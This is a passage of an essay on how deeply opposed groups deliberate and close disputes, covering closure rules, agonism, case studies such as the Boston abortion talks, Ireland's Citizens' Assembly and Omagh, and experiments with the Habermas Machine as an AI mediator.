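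Some people refuse to take part at all. Young (2001), in *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy*, imagines an activist who thinks that ordinary procedures only reinforce the status quo and so prefers to march or boycott. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends deliberation against this activist and raises challenges of his own. An obvious challenge is that activists may be wrong too, and are less likely to find out if they talk only to each other. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, takes a middle position, that people committed to deliberation may use pressure when power is very unequal, but only after trying persuasion in good faith, and in proportion to the obstacle. Young herself concluded that one should accept both deliberation and activism, and "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them" (quoted in Drake,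 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*).

### Communities that reject equal standing

A community may believe that only elders, men or clergy should discuss its affairs. Outsiders take a side whether they insist on equal participation or deal only with the recognised leaders, since the second choice favours the leaders over everyone who is not allowed to speak. Deveaux points out in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women* that formal equality may not help much, because people carry private relations of subordination into political discussions. A woman who depends on her father-in-law for a home might not contradict him in a meeting.

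South Africa faced this problem in the 1990s when it reformed the customary law of marriage. Officials consulted traditional leaders, many of whom wanted to preserve men's authority, as well as women's organisations. The 1998 Act kept bridewealth and polygamy but gave wives equal legal status and required a court to approve a property contract before a husband could take another wife. Neither side got the law it wanted. The new constitution protected both custom and sexual equality, so each side could appeal to it.

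Liberals have two good replies to the charge that their procedures are biased. One is to admit that equal standing is a moral commitment and defend it. People who deny women a hearing cannot claim to know what the women of their community want, so their own appeal to the community is in doubt. The other reply is to ask for less. Even if the elders do not accept that women are their equals in everything, they may agree to separate meetings or written statements because they want an agreement that people will keep. This may leave much of the inequality in place, but it brings out more of the objections.

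### Six ways to close a discussion

Habermas describes justification as something that could continue indefinitely, but real discussions end before anyone has heard every argument. Villagers facing a drought, for example, have to decide sooner. The common rules for ending discussion and making a decision differ mainly in what people must already have in common to use them and in who tends to win.

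| Closure rule | What the parties must share | Whom it tends to favour | What happens to a permanent minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A list of voters and an agreed question | The larger group, and whoever frames the question | It can lose every time |
| Supermajority or veto | The same, and a known default if the proposal fails | People content with the present arrangement | It can stop changes but cannot make any |
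| Lottery | A belief that every option in the draw deserves a chance | Small groups, compared with a vote | It wins some of the time, by luck |
| Taking turns | A series of similar decisions, and trust that each side will hand over | Whoever has the turn when the stakes are highest | It wins on a timetable |
| Separate jurisdictions | A boundary, and a way to tell who belongs on each side | Established leaders within each group | It becomes a majority in its own area |
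| Exit | Freedom to leave, and somewhere to go | People with money and few ties | It escapes the decision but loses what it leaves behind |

Suppose 70 farming households and 30 temple households disagree every summer about how to use one week's water. The farming households want it for their fields, and the temple households want it to fill a sacred tank for a festival. Over ten summers, the rules that do not divide the community would give these results.

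| Rule | Summers for the fields | Summers for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss each summer | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Drawing one household's ballot each summer | 7 on average | 3 on average |
| Taking turns in proportion to numbers | 7 | 3 |

People often accept losing a vote because they expect to win another one, but the temple members don't expect to. Unionists won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament between 1921 and 1972, so the nationalist minority never governed. A majority vote also takes no account of how much the water matters to each household. The temple members might say that it matters far more to them than to the farmers, but the village would need a common scale to build that into the rule. And with three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did over the dam.

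If the village draws one ballot, each household has the same chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying about which option they want. The temple members would still have a 2.8% chance of losing ten summers in a row (0.7¹⁰). Lotteries seem most reasonable when the options are on a par or incomparable, because the draw then doesn't override a better one. In January 2018, officials in Virginia drew a name from a bowl to settle a tied election that decided which party controlled the lower house. But a person who believes that one option is murder will not agree to a lottery that includes it. The parties first have to agree on which options are acceptable, a form of preference meta-consensus.

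Taking turns guarantees the temple members their three summers. It works badly when one year matters much more than the others, as in a severe drought, and it does not work at all for irreversible decisions, such as whether to flood a valley.

Separate jurisdictions can help when the parties can divide what they share. In the 1970s Switzerland let the French-speaking districts in the north of canton Bern vote on forming their own canton. Districts and villages near the new border then voted on which side to join. The canton of Jura began in 1979, but the dispute continued in the town of Moutier until residents voted to leave Bern in 2021. Each new boundary tends to leave some people on the side they did not want, and a group that governs its own affairs may treat its dissenters worse than the larger majority would have.

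Those dissenters may be free to leave, but they would lose something by doing so. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba for joining another church could not take a share of the property, all of which the colony held in common. The Yavapai could not have left without losing the dispute, because their claim was to a particular place.

### Why a veto protects the status quo

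The result of requiring unanimous consent depends on where the parties start, although the rule looks fair because nobody can be overruled. For example, two villages might have the same households and wishes as before, but in one the week's water has always gone to the fields, and in the other it has always filled the tank.

| Rule for changing the arrangement | Village that starts with the fields | Village that starts with the tank |
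|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Fields | Fields |
| Three quarters | Fields | Tank |
| Unanimity | Fields | Tank |

The farmers have 70 votes and the temple members 30, so neither group can reach three quarters. Under the stricter rules, whoever already has the water keeps it. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, counts every voter alike, treats the two options alike, and breaks a tie if one voter moves towards either option. A veto does not treat the options alike, because a single vote can keep things as they are while a change needs every vote.

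Under the 1998 peace settlement, thirty members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could require a measure to win support from both unionists and nationalists, so that neither community could dominate the other. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party used this rule. A rule meant to protect one kind of minority had kept in force a law that disadvantaged same-sex couples. The British parliament changed the law in 2019, while the Assembly was not sitting.

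A veto can still be justified. If a proposal would destroy something irreplaceable, such as a burial ground, it is reasonable to require more support for going ahead than for waiting. People who have good reason to fear the majority may also refuse to join a common institution unless they have a veto. But its supporters should defend the veto on those grounds, not as a way to avoid choosing between the two sides.

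Making the default less attractive to either side can soften the effect. The village might agree that if neither proposal wins enough votes, each group gets half the week's water. Or the existing arrangement might expire after five years, so its supporters have to win votes too.

### Mouffe on adversaries and enemies

Chantal Mouffe thinks philosophers have worried too much about how to reach agreement. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that democracy should contain it without trying to dissolve it. She distinguishes antagonism, a struggle between enemies who want to destroy each other, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

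Mouffe also denies that any procedure is purely neutral. Following Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a rule only if they already agree in many of their judgements about how to apply it. For example, two groups may both accept the rule "everyone may speak" but disagree about whether a hymn counts as speaking. She adds that when a discussion closes, somebody has decided to exclude the other possibilities and should take responsibility for that decision instead of attributing it to reason. Her argument is a useful warning to a chair who announces that "the meeting has concluded" something.

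She also claims that too much emphasis on consensus makes people apathetic, or leads them to express their passions through religious and ethnic hostility. This may be true in places, but she does not test it. The rise of the far right in Europe has other possible explanations, including economic decline and migration.

Defenders of deliberation reply that Mouffe needs more agreement than she admits. The adversaries in her theory share a "conflictual consensus": they all accept liberty and equality but interpret them differently. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe says that people who reject this consensus remain enemies and cannot join the contest. She therefore draws a boundary much as Rawls does with his reasonable citizens. Hampshire's boundary is wider because he asks only that each side get a hearing.

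Andrew Knops added in 2007 that Mouffe does not explain how enemies become adversaries, and that they could hardly do so without the mutual understanding of claims that deliberation is meant to produce. Other theorists have moved closer to her. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, argues that self-interest and negotiation have a legitimate place in deliberation, because people cannot settle a conflict of interests fairly if they have to pretend it does not exist. The remaining difference is largely about what to expect from compromise. Mouffe regards every compromise as a pause in the conflict, whereas many deliberative theorists hope that some compromises will change the parties.

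If she is right that conflict is permanent, people choosing a closure rule have reason to prefer decisions that the losers can try to reverse, and to avoid ones that leave them unable to compete again.

### What the winners owe

Even a fair decision can leave an obligation unmet. In 1965 Bernard Williams compared conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief. Someone who gives up one of two inconsistent beliefs has no reason to miss it. But if she cannot keep two promises and breaks the less important one, the broken promise still matters, and she may owe an apology or an explanation even though she chose correctly. Philosophers call what is left over "moral residue" or a "moral remainder."

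*Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment*, an article about judges who face such conflicts, argues that procedures for reaching consensus cannot wholly remove them. It also argues that something important is lost when the law refuses on principle to recognise incommensurable values. A judge who writes that the losing side's claim had no weight tells that side something false and makes the same claim easier to ignore next time.

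Suppose the villagers vote to use the festival week's water on the fields. The farmers could first say what the temple members have lost, in words the temple members would accept. They could use no more water than they need, pay for a smaller tank, and agree to reconsider the decision after a wet year. Laws that permit abortion often let doctors with moral objections refuse to perform one, which also recognises a value that lost the vote.

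Money can be the wrong remedy for a loss. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux for the government's seizure of the Black Hills in 1877. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land and fear that accepting payment would end their claim to it.

Even people who thought Hal was right to take the insulin could think he had wronged Carla. Cases like this are hard to square with a monist's possible objection that the better option leaves only regret. On that view, regret is useful but doesn't show that anything is still owed. A more serious question is what people owe to a value they consider mistaken. When the opponents of white supremacy won, they owed its supporters fair trials and the vote, but did not owe white supremacy itself any recognition. Winners who reject the losing value altogether probably have duties only to the people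 who hold it, while those who accept the value but rank it lower have something further to make up for.

### Whether a closure rule is an arbiter under another name

A closure rule, like an external arbiter, binds people who disagree with the result. If the farmers win the vote, the temple members lose the water even if they think the farmers' reasons are bad. Most people never chose the rules they live under. People can also often predict who would win under each rule, so choosing the rule may amount to choosing the winner. The choice also relies on values. Giving each household one vote, for example, denies that priests know better than farmers how to use sacred water. On this view, the parties have still submitted to an outside standard, even though they no longer call it one.

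The opposing argument is that a closure rule, unlike an arbiter, need not judge which option is better. If Watt had used the weighted accounts to choose between the dams, he would have implied that the winning plan was better, whereas tossing a coin would not have implied this. Losing a vote shows that the temple members had fewer supporters, but they can still say that the majority was wrong. In 1962 Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy, because a losing voter seems to believe both that her policy should go ahead and that the majority's should. The two beliefs are compatible if one is about which policy is best and the other is about who is entitled to decide. Each party may also have its own reason to accept the rule, as the temple members would if their scripture required them to keep the peace with their neighbours.

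The second case is stronger where the parties made the rule themselves and can change it, and weaker the less power the losers have to change it. The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem falls between the two. Greek Orthodox, Roman Catholic and Armenian clergy hold services there on a fixed timetable and look after separate chapels, under an arrangement that an Ottoman decree confirmed in 1852. The arrangement began as an arbiter's verdict, but the churches have kept it long after the empire fell because each fears what it might lose by reopening the question. They also have to agree on major repairs to the parts they share. British engineers braced the shrine around the tomb with iron girders in 1947, but the churches did not agree to restore it until 2016, a year after Israeli police briefly closed it as unsafe.

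A group that tries to choose a closure rule fairly needs a fair way to make that choice, then a fair way to choose that method, and so on without end. Requiring a unanimous choice might stop the regress, but it favors anyone who can manage without a rule. In practice, people seldom start without existing institutions. Hampshire observes that these mostly survive from the settlement of old conflicts, and that people respect them largely because they are familiar. The groups that lost those conflicts may respect them less. They have a fair claim to ask for the rule itself to be discussed, preferably before the next dispute, when nobody yet knows whom a change would help.

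## What happened when opposed groups deliberated

A fair procedure gives opponents some reason to talk, but it doesn't guarantee that talking will achieve anything. The evidence on whether it does comes from a few cases in which opponents, or ordinary members of a divided public, discussed a moral or political conflict. Some were experiments with questionnaires. Others were real attempts to calm or settle a dispute, recorded mainly in what people later said and did.

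### The Boston abortion talks

On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot and killed a receptionist at each of two clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, and wounded five other people. The governor of Massachusetts and the Catholic archbishop of Boston called for talks between leaders on the two sides of the abortion debate.

The Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that runs dialogues on divisive issues, invited six women to four confidential meetings. The three supporters of abortion rights included the head of the state's Planned Parenthood league and an Episcopal priest. The three opponents, all Catholics, included a lawyer and the director of the archdiocese's Pro-Life Office. The six women kept meeting for five and a half years, for a total of more than 150 hours. They kept the talks secret until January 2001, when *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001) described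 them in The Boston Globe.

The organisers wanted the women to talk openly, build respect, calm the public rhetoric and reduce the risk of more shootings. They did not ask for common ground or a compromise. Two facilitators ran the meetings. The women agreed not to interrupt, grandstand or attack each other, and to speak for themselves rather than their organisations. They also agreed not to argue for their cause, which some still found agonisingly hard years later.

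At the first meeting, the pro-choice and pro-life women could not agree on what to call each other. Nicki Gamble of Planned Parenthood would not call her opponents "pro-life" because she believed her own cause was pro-life too, and she still refused to in 2001. The pro-choice women would not say "unborn baby" and the pro-life women would not say "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus".

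These arguments about words were partly tactical, since each name favours one side. But the women also had different standards of moral argument. The pro-life members wrote that they believed in one universal truth, which faith and reason both support. The pro-choice members recognised no such single truth and said that a moral decision means weighing a broad range of values, including a woman's relationships and responsibilities. The women reported that at times one side could not even comprehend the other's beliefs. This comes fairly close to conceptual incommensurability, although they had much else in common. While writing their article, for instance, they reached an impasse over the Declaration of Independence because both sides cherished it but read it differently.

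Their language changed first. They listed the words that made it hard for them to think clearly, such as "murderers" for one side and "products of conception" for the other. A year after the shootings, a Globe reporter who knew nothing of the meetings wrote that at least some activists had toned down their rhetoric. Frances Hogan, the lawyer, said on national radio that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder.

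Their conduct changed as well. In February 1996 a minister from Virginia who had praised Salvi's attack planned to visit Boston. The three pro-life women wrote to say he was not welcome in Massachusetts. He did not come, and some of his allies accused the women of betraying the cause. Pro-life leaders also warned Gamble when they thought she might be in immediate physical danger.

The six women did not change their positions on abortion. All six said they had become firmer in their views, and they described their two outlooks as irreconcilable. Years later, National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue* quoted Hogan as saying that there was no common ground but it helped to talk across the chasm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Abortion Talks* describes affection between women who had once thought of each other only as enemies.

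The talks are limited evidence because the organisers chose six people who were willing to come, and most of what is known about the effects comes from those six and their facilitators. The softer public tone may be partly due to the shock of the murders and the appeals that followed. The letter and the warnings are better evidence of trust than friendly remarks would be, because they carried some risk for the pro-life women. Nobody can say whether the talks prevented any violence, but they do show that people can understand an opposing framework well without moving towards it. The earlier worry that understanding sharpens a conflict was partly right, since the women disagreed more firmly afterwards, though they also became less dangerous to each other.

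### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Unlike the women in Boston, Ireland had a decision to make. In 1983 about 67% of voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment and several other subjects.

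The Assembly consisted of 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company chose the citizens as a random sample meant to reflect the country's mix of gender, age, region and social class. Members received expenses but no pay, and 17 of the original 99 withdrew before the first working meeting and had to be replaced. People who agree to give up several weekends without pay may differ from those who refuse, even if the two groups match in age and region.

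Members spent four weekends on the subject between November 2016 and March 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and talked at round tables with facilitators. Women affected by the law also gave personal evidence, for which Laffoy specially thanked them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*. Members therefore heard stories as well as arguments, much as Iris Marion Young had recommended. At a fifth weekend in April, they agreed on the issues and exact wording for the ballot papers, then voted (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

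The Citizens' Assembly voted in stages. In *Ballot 1*, members voted on whether the article should stay in full. A majority voting yes would have ended the process, but 87% voted no.

| What members voted on | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the constitutional article in full | 87% against |
| Replacing it with a provision that explicitly lets parliament legislate on abortion | 51 votes to 38 in favour |
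| Allowing abortion for social and economic reasons | 72% in favour |
| Allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% in favour |

The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports the 51–38 vote and notes that members used an amended ballot paper. The figures on abortion for social and economic reasons come from IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws*, and the figures on abortion on request come from The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017).

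None of these votes changed the law. The Irish Examiner's *Everything you need to know about the Citizens' Assembly recommendations on abortion* explains that changing the constitution required a referendum, while the recommendations about when abortion should be legal were a matter for parliament. A parliamentary committee then recommended a referendum on repeal. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the amendment. Later that year, parliament legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

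The discussion and the votes had different effects in this case, which people often cite as an example of deliberation resolving a moral conflict. In the discussion, ordinary citizens examined the question in detail, heard from the women it affected, and broke "for or against abortion" into narrower questions. This probably made it easier for politicians to act, because they could point to a careful recommendation from people who did not face re-election.

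The Assembly and the referendum both reached their decisions by vote. After five weekends, 36% of those who voted on abortion on request still did not support it. Laffoy acknowledged the remaining disagreement by promising to include dissenting views in her report. In the referendum, the third of voters who wanted to keep the amendment were outvoted.

It is also hard to say how much the Assembly changed anyone's opinion, because the ballots recorded only members' final views. Public opinion had been shifting for decades, and in a 2018 exit poll most voters said they had made up their minds long before the campaign. The country might well have repealed the amendment anyway, perhaps later and after a worse debate.

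### Catholic and Protestant parents in Omagh

In January 2007, a team from Newcastle, Stanford and Belfast questioned people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, before and after a discussion to find out whether it changed them. Omagh was a difficult place to try this because a car bomb had killed 29 people there in 1998. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) gives the reasons to expect such discussions to fail. People in a divided society may not trust the other side or listen with an open mind, and they may see its arguments as a cover for its own interests.

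The team held a Deliberative Poll about schools in Northern Ireland, using the method behind List and colleagues' data but shortening the usual weekend to one day. Most Catholic children there attend Catholic schools and most Protestant children attend state ones, but falling pupil numbers were forcing schools to consider sharing. According to Participedia's *A Deliberative Poll on Education Policy in Northern Ireland* (2011), interviewers questioned 565 parents of school-age children at random addresses, 127 of them came to the discussion, and 121 answered the questions again at the end.

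After deliberating, each community had a better opinion of the other. The table's figures come from *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), a set of results slides by Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast.

| Opinion of the other community | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants were trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
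| Protestants who thought Catholics were open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were trustworthy | 47% | 62% |

These are large changes for a single day, but feelings of warmth changed much less. The share of all participants who viewed Protestants favourably rose from 54% to 55%, and the share who viewed Catholics favourably rose from 54% to 59%. It seems people can decide their neighbours are reasonable without liking them much more.

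Parents also learned a good deal about the school system. The proportion who knew that schools receive more money for older pupils rose from 22% to 79%. Some policy opinions changed too, with support for keeping every existing type of school falling from 60% to 43% and support for partnerships with the closest schools rising from 60% to 72%. But opinion hardly changed on the questions most directly about religious mixing, where most of these parents were already in favour. Support for teaching pupils from partner schools in mixed classes went from 79% to 80%, and support for more integrated schools fell slightly, from 72% to 69%.

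*How Can You Think That?* (2013) uses the same event to test whether people learned the reasons for views they opposed. For each of four policies, such as a balanced enrolment of Catholic and Protestant pupils, researchers asked participants to list up to five reasons that supporters would give and up to five that opponents would give. They put the same questions to a control group of 150 people who had not attended.

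Immediately after the event, participants listed at least 35% more arguments than the control group. Catholics and Protestants learned at about the same rate, and groups with a wider mix of opinions learned more. People who had opposed a policy learned reasons in its favour, but supporters learned less about the case against it, perhaps because so many participants favoured the policies that few argued against them.

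A month later 93 of the participants answered again. They listed far fewer arguments than they had at the end of the day, though still somewhat more than the control group. They may have forgotten some, or put less effort into a questionnaire at home. Opinion changed significantly on only one of the four policies the researchers examined, and they found no sign that learning arguments had caused people to change their views on policy.

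Three quarters of the participants were women, and Catholics were less likely than Protestants to accept the invitation. The figures on trust come from the end of a friendly day, when people may give generous answers. A more serious limit is that Catholics and Protestants in Omagh did not differ much on these school policies. The event brought together two communities with a violent history, but they did not have to settle a question on which their frameworks conflicted.

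*What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* comes closer to that test. A mini-public is a small group of citizens chosen to discuss an issue on behalf of everyone else. Researchers in Northern Ireland held one on social policy and another on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Irish Republic, the question at the centre of the old conflict. They expected the constitutional discussion to be worse, but participants rated it more highly than the one on social policy. Participants also reported changing their minds significantly less on the constitutional question. Both findings rely on self-reports, but they resemble the result in Boston, where people had a good, serious discussion about a basic commitment and still kept it.

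Todd, McEvoy and Deane held a series of "deliberative cafés" on both sides of the Irish border to discuss the island's constitutional future. Their post, *Translocal Deliberation* (2026), offers the organisers' reflections, so it is more useful for planning such events than as evidence of what they achieve.

### When like-minded people deliberate

The makeup of a deliberating group matters a great deal. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They put liberals in small groups with other liberals and conservatives with other conservatives. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

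The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Many of the conservatives, for example, were fairly neutral about an international treaty on global warming before the discussion and strongly against it afterwards. A second paper, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), reports that opinions within each group also became more alike. The opinions participants gave anonymously had shifted too, so they were not just going along with the others in public.

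The study had only sixty-three participants, from two cities, and no mixed groups for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from talking with like-minded people and how much from talking about politics at all. But psychologists have found the same tendency, which they call group polarisation, in many other experiments since the 1960s. One common explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly offer arguments for the view they already hold. Another is that people like to be at least as committed as those around them.

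*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger American experiment with a different result. In 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the country met for a long weekend to discuss five major issues, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. Those who took part moved closer together on many policies and felt much less hostile towards the other party. They had mixed groups, balanced briefings and trained moderators, all of which the Colorado experiment had deliberately left out. These differences explain why the results differed, but it is impossible to tell from the two experiments which feature mattered most.

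Quicker ways of reducing hostility have smaller effects. In a 2025 meta-analysis, the political scientists Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled 77 attempts to reduce dislike between American partisans. On average, these raised warmth towards the other party by about five points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gains tended to fade. Many of the attempts were brief exercises rather than long discussions, so the result is not direct evidence against deliberation, but it is a reason to check how participants feel some months after a weekend of deliberation.

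Separate meetings can bring out objections that people would not voice in front of their elders, but the Colorado result suggests that a group that meets only with its own members may become more united and more extreme. Organisers could sensibly hold separate meetings first and then joint ones, though the Colorado study did not test that.

### Money and symbolic concessions

Nobody in these discussions had to give up something they regarded as sacred. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied how people react when a peace deal requires them to, using surveys rather than discussions. The surveys presented hypothetical deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or a smaller Islamist group.

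All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers separated those who merely disliked the compromises from "moral absolutists", who ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up part of the Land of Israel, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return to their former homes, and roughly 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

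Each participant then read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. These are two of the sets.

| Version | Deal shown to Palestinian students | Deal shown to Israeli settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Two states, and Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Two states, and Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank but absorbs no refugees |
| With money | Israel also pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
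| With a symbolic concession | Israel also recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them | Palestinians also give up any claim to the right of return, which is sacred to them |

As an economist would expect, extra money made people who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The pattern was the same in some versions where the extra benefit was a life free of war instead of cash.

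A symbolic concession from the other side made absolutists less hostile. Among the Palestinian students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518). For example, if 20% of them would have reacted that strongly to the basic deal, about 11% would have done so with the apology. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Among the settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell to a quarter.

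Symbolic concessions such as an apology seem to have mattered because the other side was also giving up something sacred. They do not seem to have served as evidence that it would keep its word, since participants did not think that deals with one were any more likely to succeed. The settlers' deal already said that Israel would absorb no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation made little practical difference to it.

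This fits the way some leaders talked. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, said in a 2006 interview that Israel should first apologise for 1948, and then they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders to compare their responses with those of the people they represent. The finding also helps explain why the Yavapai took an offer of money for their land as an insult.

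The deals were hypothetical, and answering a survey is different from accepting a treaty. People could be less angry about a deal and still reject it. Some of the effects on support for violence were also weaker than others. The effect among settlers who read about a symbolic concession narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with a lenient one-sided test.

Later studies found something similar elsewhere. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that students at Islamic schools in Indonesia became less willing to compromise over sharia when researchers offered a material incentive. Another experiment, in Iran, concerned the country's nuclear programme, which is far too recent to be an ancient religious commitment. Teeming Multitudes' blog post *Scientific American on negotiating sacred values* (2010) quotes a description of the experiment,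 in which participants read about a deal for Iran to give up the programme and the United States to cut military aid to Israel. One version also gave Iran money, and that offer backfired among participants who held the programme sacred.

However, these studies come largely from the same circle of researchers. Ginges and Atran ran the Indonesian study and helped with the Iranian one. A large, preregistered replication by a separate team would make the finding much more secure. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* adds that Palestinians who held the issues sacred were also less open to social influence. If so, discussion may be least likely to move the people whose agreement a peace deal most needs.

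### Four results that people confuse

When someone says that a dialogue "worked", they may mean any of four things. Each needs a different check.

| Result | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Can people state their opponents' reasons in a form the opponents would accept? |
| Mutual respect | Do they treat their opponents as honest and reasonable, including when it costs them something? |
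| Changed opinion | Do they give a different answer about the issue itself, in private and some time later? |
| A workable decision | Has somebody decided what to do, and do people, including those who disagree, act on it? |

The cases do not support treating mutual understanding, respect, changed minds and decisions as successive steps. The Boston leaders came to respect each other, but their opinions moved apart if they moved at all. The liberals and conservatives in Colorado changed their opinions without meeting an opponent. Omagh's parents learned new arguments and changed some of their views, but learning the arguments does not seem to have caused the change. Ireland reached a decision while a third of its voters still disagreed. Discussion can also have effects outside this list. List and colleagues found that it can make people's rankings more orderly without bringing them to the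 same first choice.

Pursuing one of these results can hinder another. The Boston women thought their rule against arguing for a cause had kept the talks alive, but the same rule would have been absurd in an assembly that had to recommend a law. A firm deadline and a ballot help a group decide, but they also encourage members to count supporters instead of listening. An organiser who wants fewer threats against clinics therefore needs a different kind of meeting from an organiser who wants a new abortion law. Anyone judging a mediator, human or machine, should also distinguish between these results, because a group may agree on a statement that most members endorse without understanding each other any better.

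## Language models as mediators between disagreeing people

Even people who have talked for hours may struggle to find wording they can all accept. The women in Boston settled uneasily on "human fetus", and Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to agree on its ballot papers before it could vote. A large language model, a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text, can draft such wording in seconds. Researchers have tested whether groups accept what it writes and whether they are less divided afterwards.

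The first large test of a language model as a mediator used the "Habermas Machine", which a team led from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of discourse ethics. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. The system works like a human "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then puts a proposal to everyone.

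### How the Habermas Machine works

About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes roughly fifteen minutes.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
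4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, which decides the winner.
6. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

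*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, gives 32 as an example number of drafts. It also reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that members endorsed.

The voting rule matters because many drafts are nearly identical. Suppose P is a statement in favour of votes at 16, and Q1, Q2 and Q3 are three versions of a statement that the voting age should fall only after schools teach more about politics.

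| Members | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Two | P, Q1, Q2, Q3 |
| One | Q1, Q2, Q3, P |
| One | Q2, Q3, Q1, P |
| One | Q3, Q1, Q2, P |

If only first choices counted, P would win with two votes, although three of the five members rank it last. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that stops near-copies from splitting the vote. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. Q1 beats P by three votes to two, Q2 by four to one and Q3 by three to two, so Q1 wins. If no statement beats all the others, as in the voting cycle over the dam, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory.

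### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and choosing one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

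The language model had a modest lead over human mediators who were amateurs and wrote their statements without a round of criticism. The result is therefore little evidence of how it would compare with professionals who spend months with the parties, as the facilitators in Boston did.

Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. To check whether they preferred it only because they had put work into it, the team asked another 245 people to write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. These participants ranked that version's statements higher.

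The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every five groups. In most rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

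Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their groups came no closer together. Tessler and colleagues infer that the mediation had an effect beyond exposing people to other views. That seems right, but these participants couldn't question or answer each other, so the experiment does not compare machine mediation with conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when they had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. The procedure may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement.

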